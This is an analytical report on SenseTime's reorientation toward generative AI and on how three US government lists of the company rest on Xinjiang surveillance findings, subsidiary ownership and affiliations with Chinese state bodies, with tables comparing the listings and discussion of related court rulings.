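SenseTime completed a major reorganisation around generative AI about three years after its listing, according to Reuters' *China’s SenseTime reshapes to focus on generative AI growth*. SenseTime (2026) reports that generative AI brought in 2.33 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of its 2.91 billion yuan in revenue. Computer vision brought in 500 million yuan, about 17 percent.

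Under international accounting rules, SenseTime also made its first profit since listing, 620 million yuan, partly because of gains in the estimated value of its investments in other AI businesses. Its adjusted result, which has traditionally excluded such gains and share-based pay, was a loss of 390 million yuan, 67 percent smaller than a year earlier. Its ordinary business was therefore still losing money, so it had reason to want large customers such as government bodies and state enterprises.

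SenseTime's shift from computer vision to generative AI does not show that it has become less dependent on the state for revenue, because both categories describe the product rather than the buyer. A language model sold to a city government to answer residents' questions would count as generative AI, and cameras that a private shopping centre buys to count its visitors would fall under computer vision.

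SenseTime has state customers for its new products. It lists government among more than 20 industries that use its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Users of Raccoon, its office assistant, include China's three major telecommunications operators, all state-controlled, and Kylin Software, an operating system maker in a state-owned electronics group. These companies are part of the state sector, but they have their own budgets and commercial needs, so selling to them is different from selling to a police force or ministry.

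SenseTime's computing business, which includes the Lingang centre, may also have government users. The company lists "city-level intelligent applications" among the fields it serves, alongside scientific research, video generation and robotics. It does not name the cities or say what they pay.

Sales to the state could be large even if they are only a small part of what SenseTime now sells. If government bodies and state enterprises accounted for 15 percent of generative AI revenue, they would have paid about 350 million yuan in the first half of 2026, more than the smart city business earned in all of 2023.

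## How far do US restrictions on SenseTime rest on its state ties?

The United States has put SenseTime or a subsidiary on three lists, and only the latest listing rests on the company's ties to state bodies. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 over repression in Xinjiang, and the Treasury listed a subsidiary in 2021 over software for identifying Uyghurs. The Pentagon added SenseTime to its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025 and later gave affiliations with SASAC and MIIT as its reasons. None of the three departments cited SenseTime's 2018 platform status in its published reasons.

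| List | Name on the list | Published reason | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, October 2019 | "Sense Time", at a Beijing address | Part in human rights abuses in Xinjiang | Exporters need a licence to supply it with US technology |
| NS-CMIC List, December 2021 | SenseTime Group Limited, a subsidiary | Owns a company that developed software to identify Uyghurs | US persons may not trade its public securities |
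| 1260H List, January 2025 | SenseTime Group, Inc., the parent | Affiliation with SASAC and MIIT (given in 2026) | The Pentagon may not buy from it |

### The Entity List and Xinjiang

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Entity List, an export control. A committee of officials from several departments decides which parties go on it. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the legal test. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts", that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Adding a party takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

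On 9 October 2019 the bureau added 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese companies to the Entity List. It said all 28 had been implicated in abuses during China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It said the companies had enabled these abuses.

The bureau did not publish what each company had done or name any SenseTime contract or product, so it is unclear whether the policing venture with Leon, which SenseTime had left six months earlier, was part of the case. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua and two other companies include addresses in Xinjiang, while SenseTime's only address is in a Beijing science park. That address is weak evidence of where its software ended up, since SenseTime sold much of it through contractors.

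Surveillance work explains the choice of companies better than their role in running national AI platforms. Five of the eight companies held platforms by then (SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision), but Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent also held them and stayed off the list, while the camera maker Dahua was listed without one. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the bureau appeared to be using the list for the first time against companies accused of human rights violations where the case did not otherwise involve goods under US export rules.

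Anyone sending SenseTime an item covered by those rules now needs a licence, which the bureau refuses by default. It reviews a few categories case by case, including some medical products and consumer goods that protect against chemical or biological agents.

### A surveillance finding on a "military-industrial" list

The Treasury's list is formally called the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. "Non-SDN" distinguishes it from the Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes its targets' assets. The Treasury made no finding about SenseTime involving weapons or the armed forces, although the list's name suggests one.

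The legal test for these restrictions has changed since the original order of November 2020, which covered companies linked to the Chinese military. In *Executive Order 14032*, President Biden (2021) extended the order to surveillance technology, on the grounds that using it for repression or serious human rights abuse also threatened US security. The Treasury can now list a company that operates, or has ever operated, in China's defence or surveillance technology sector, or one that owns or controls such a company. The listed company does not need to have a military customer or a state shareholder.

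The US Treasury's sanctions relied on SenseTime's ownership of a subsidiary, not on state ownership of SenseTime. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, SenseTime Group Limited wholly owned Shenzhen Sensetime Technology, which had developed face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. As evidence, the Treasury cited the Shenzhen company's patent applications, which highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

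A patent application is good evidence of what a company has developed, or says it has developed, but it does not show that police used the technology. The Treasury did not need to prove that they did. SenseTime sold video analysis software to police and city governments, so it would probably have met the legal test even without the ethnicity software. Because the order covers past business, SenseTime's later retreat from smart city work does not remove the basis for the listing.

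Six days later the US Treasury listed eight more Chinese technology companies on similar grounds, accusing them of supporting the biometric surveillance of minorities, especially Uyghurs (*Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, 2021).

SenseTime rejected the accusations. In its *Company Statement*, the company regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension", pointed to its ethics council, which has outside members, and said it had complied with applicable laws "in all material respects". The statement did not discuss the patent applications. Compliance with Chinese law is a weak answer to this charge, because the Chinese authorities themselves carried out the surveillance that the Treasury objected to.

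### The delayed share sale

The Treasury acted three days after SenseTime published the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, and SenseTime postponed the sale so that investors could consider the news.

In the supplemental prospectus, the company explained why it thought the sale could go ahead. Its US lawyers, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, advised that the ban covered only the securities of SenseTime Group Limited, which had none on the market and no plans to issue any. Investors in Hong Kong would be buying shares in its parent, SenseTime Group Inc. Under the Treasury's published guidance, a listing applies only to the named legal entity, not to its parent or subsidiaries. On this view, Americans could buy the new shares and keep any they already held. The ban would not take effect until 8 February 2022.

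SenseTime chose to exclude US investors from the offering as a precaution, because US rules were still "dynamic and evolving". It warned that the Treasury might later list the parent company too, although it described its products as civilian and commercial and "not for any military application". Chinese state investors supplied most of the replacement money, so the sanction increased state ownership of SenseTime even though it was not based on that ownership.

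### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 US defence law requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States. The term is much broader than it sounds. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a company can qualify if certain Chinese government bodies own it, control it or are affiliated with it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. These bodies include the armed forces and the police, but also the state-assets regulator (SASAC) and the industry ministry (MIIT), which deal mainly with civilian companies.

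SenseTime first appeared on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, although some online reference pages say December 2024. Crowell's *New Year, Updated List* (2025) dates the update to 2 January, while TechNode's *US Defense Department adds Tencent, CATL, SenseTime and CloudWalk to military list* (2025) gives 6 January. The Pentagon later dated the announcement to 7 January.

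At that time the Pentagon published no reasons for listing individual companies. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that explanations first appeared in a version of the list released in February 2026. The Pentagon quickly withdrew that version ahead of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon published the current list on 8 June.

The US Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes SenseTime in two sentences, first as "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and then as a military-civil fusion contributor "because it is affiliated with MIIT". The table compares this with the reasons given for some other Chinese technology companies. PLA stands for the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

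| Company | Ties to state bodies | Why a military-civil fusion contributor |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Alibaba and Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| CloudWalk | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with SASAC | "Little Giant" award |
| Hikvision | Indirectly owned by SASAC, directly affiliated with the PLA | "Single Champion" award |
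| Yitu | Indirectly owned by SASAC, indirectly affiliated with SASAC, MIIT, the defence industry regulator and the PLA | Not given |
| Tencent | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | Not given |
| NetPosa | Affiliated with Chinese security forces and indirectly with MIIT | Not given |

The Pentagon's published case against SenseTime is thinner than its case against some other Chinese companies. The Pentagon links Yitu and Tencent to the PLA, and NetPosa, SenseTime's former partner in SenseNets, to the security forces. It makes neither link for SenseTime, and does not mention Xinjiang in its case against the company. The reasons it gives for SenseTime are the same as those for Alibaba and Baidu, two companies with very different businesses.

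### Why the Pentagon cites "Little Giants" but not the platform

MIIT gives the "Little Giant" title to specialised smaller companies and the "Single Champion" title to manufacturers that lead a narrow market. The Pentagon uses these awards under a clause covering companies that knowingly receive government assistance through scientific or industrial programmes connected with China's military planning, or that further its military-industrial goals. SenseTime's entry relies on a separate clause, for which affiliation with MIIT is enough.

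The Pentagon does not explain why it left out SenseTime's platform. One likely reason is that the platform came from MOST, which is not among the bodies whose ties the Pentagon cites in the notice. To use the assistance clause, the Pentagon would also have had to argue that the platform brought SenseTime government help and served military-industrial aims. The 2019 platform rules offer little support for either point. The Pentagon may have seen no need to make that argument because it could already rely on SenseTime's affiliation with MIIT.

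The Pentagon did not cite platform status against Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Hikvision or Yitu either. iFlytek and Megvii, which also hold platforms, are not on its list, though it may have concluded that they do not operate in the United States. Official favour is not enough to put a company on the list. The Wire China reports that US lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to add DeepSeek, the AI company that Chinese officials were promoting most heavily in 2025, but the final list of 188 companies did not include it.

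The notice also does not specify the alleged affiliations. Two funds with links to SASAC, the China Structural Reform Fund and the Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, together held about 2.5 percent of SenseTime after its listing. The Pentagon may have meant these stakes, but it calls SenseTime "affiliated" with SASAC and several other companies "indirectly owned" by it, without explaining how it distinguishes the two. The link to MIIT could be the face recognition standards group that SenseTime led from 2019, which answered to a committee affiliated with the ministry. Neither connection would show that SenseTime had worked for the armed forces. The Pentagon may have further evidence, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list.

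The list was originally a way to "name and shame" companies, according to WilmerHale, but since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or those they control. From 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover goods and services they produce, except components inside other companies' products. SenseTime probably loses little directly, since it is an unlikely supplier to the Pentagon.

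Another new law, which could matter more, requires the president to report to Congress within two years on whether companies on the Pentagon's list also qualify for the Treasury's. The Pentagon's entry names the parent, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. If the Treasury also listed the parent, it would close the gap that SenseTime's lawyers found in 2021 and bar Americans from trading those shares.

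TechNode reported that the companies added in January 2025 disputed their listing, and it detailed the replies from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. After the 2026 update, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

### Does platform status imply security cooperation?

In a 2019 report for CNAS, Gregory Allen argued that SenseTime and the other champions held their position in exchange for "extensive cooperation with China's national security community", a connection that US agencies left out of their published reasons. He cited Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law and said officials also had powerful ways to encourage cooperation without compulsion.

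The rest of Allen's evidence came from meetings, where several Chinese executives told him that they were facing much more oversight and pressure from the central government. Allen also wrote that SenseTime's consumer face recognition shared technology and infrastructure with security systems that Chinese police and intelligence agencies used. If so, SenseTime was already supplying those agencies, and its commercial progress could improve the systems they received.

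These points are better evidence that SenseTime cooperated with the state than that it did so in exchange for its platform. Allen wrote that essentially all major Chinese technology companies cooperated extensively with the military and security services, so SenseTime's cooperation cannot show that there was an exchange. The exchange is Allen's own inference, and he quotes no official or executive describing one.

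The main alternative explanation is that platform status is ordinary industrial policy. If MOST was simply recognising strong companies, as Jeffrey Ding's account suggests, there is no need to assume a secret exchange. Both explanations could be partly right, since a government can choose a company for its technical strength and still expect its help with security.

Military-civil fusion makes the question harder for outsiders to settle. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* compared several US lists with similar criteria and found only 20 of 86 entities on all of them. It concluded that the lists differ because a Chinese company's military ties are difficult to establish.

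### What courts have accepted as a state tie

US courts have not always accepted the Pentagon's reasoning. The Pentagon had listed the phone maker Xiaomi under an older law, relying on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. In March 2021 a federal judge in Washington blocked the listing. The judge read "affiliated" in that law as requiring something close to effective control and found the evidence inadequate. The Pentagon dropped the listing two months later.

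Section 1260H is broader. Its original wording covered companies affiliated with MIIT, "including research partnerships and projects", which can fall well short of control. The US District Court for the District of Columbia quoted that wording in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, and upheld the company's listing in July 2025.

DJI's case is the closest parallel to SenseTime's platform. In September 2025 the same court rejected several of the Pentagon's grounds for listing the drone maker but upheld the listing, partly because of DJI's status as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a state title that brings subsidies and tax benefits. The Pentagon could make a similar argument about SenseTime's platform, but it would need evidence of what the platform brought the company.

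According to WilmerHale, the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of section 1260H in court by June 2026, under a standard that generally defers to government agencies. A ruling for the Pentagon therefore means it had enough evidence to justify the listing, which requires less than proving that the company does military work. SenseTime can also ask the Pentagon to reconsider, arguing that the evidence was insufficient or that circumstances have changed.

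### Which SenseTime companies do the lists cover?

The Commerce Department's entry is the least clear, because it gives only the name "Sense Time" and the Beijing address. On a narrow reading, it covers only the company at that address, and SenseTime's other businesses can buy US technology without the extra licence. In September 2025, Commerce extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule would cover the Beijing company's majority-owned subsidiaries, but not its parent or sister companies.

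The Pentagon's list names SenseTime's parent company but none of its subsidiaries, though the ban on Pentagon contracts also applies to companies under SenseTime's control. According to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Defense issues updated Section 1260H Chinese military companies list*, a 2025 amendment also allows the Pentagon to treat a subsidiary as a Chinese military company in its own right if a company that meets the definition owns at least half of it. SenseTime's spin-offs, such as the chip business Sunrise, could fall outside that provision if outside investors have reduced SenseTime's stake to less than half.
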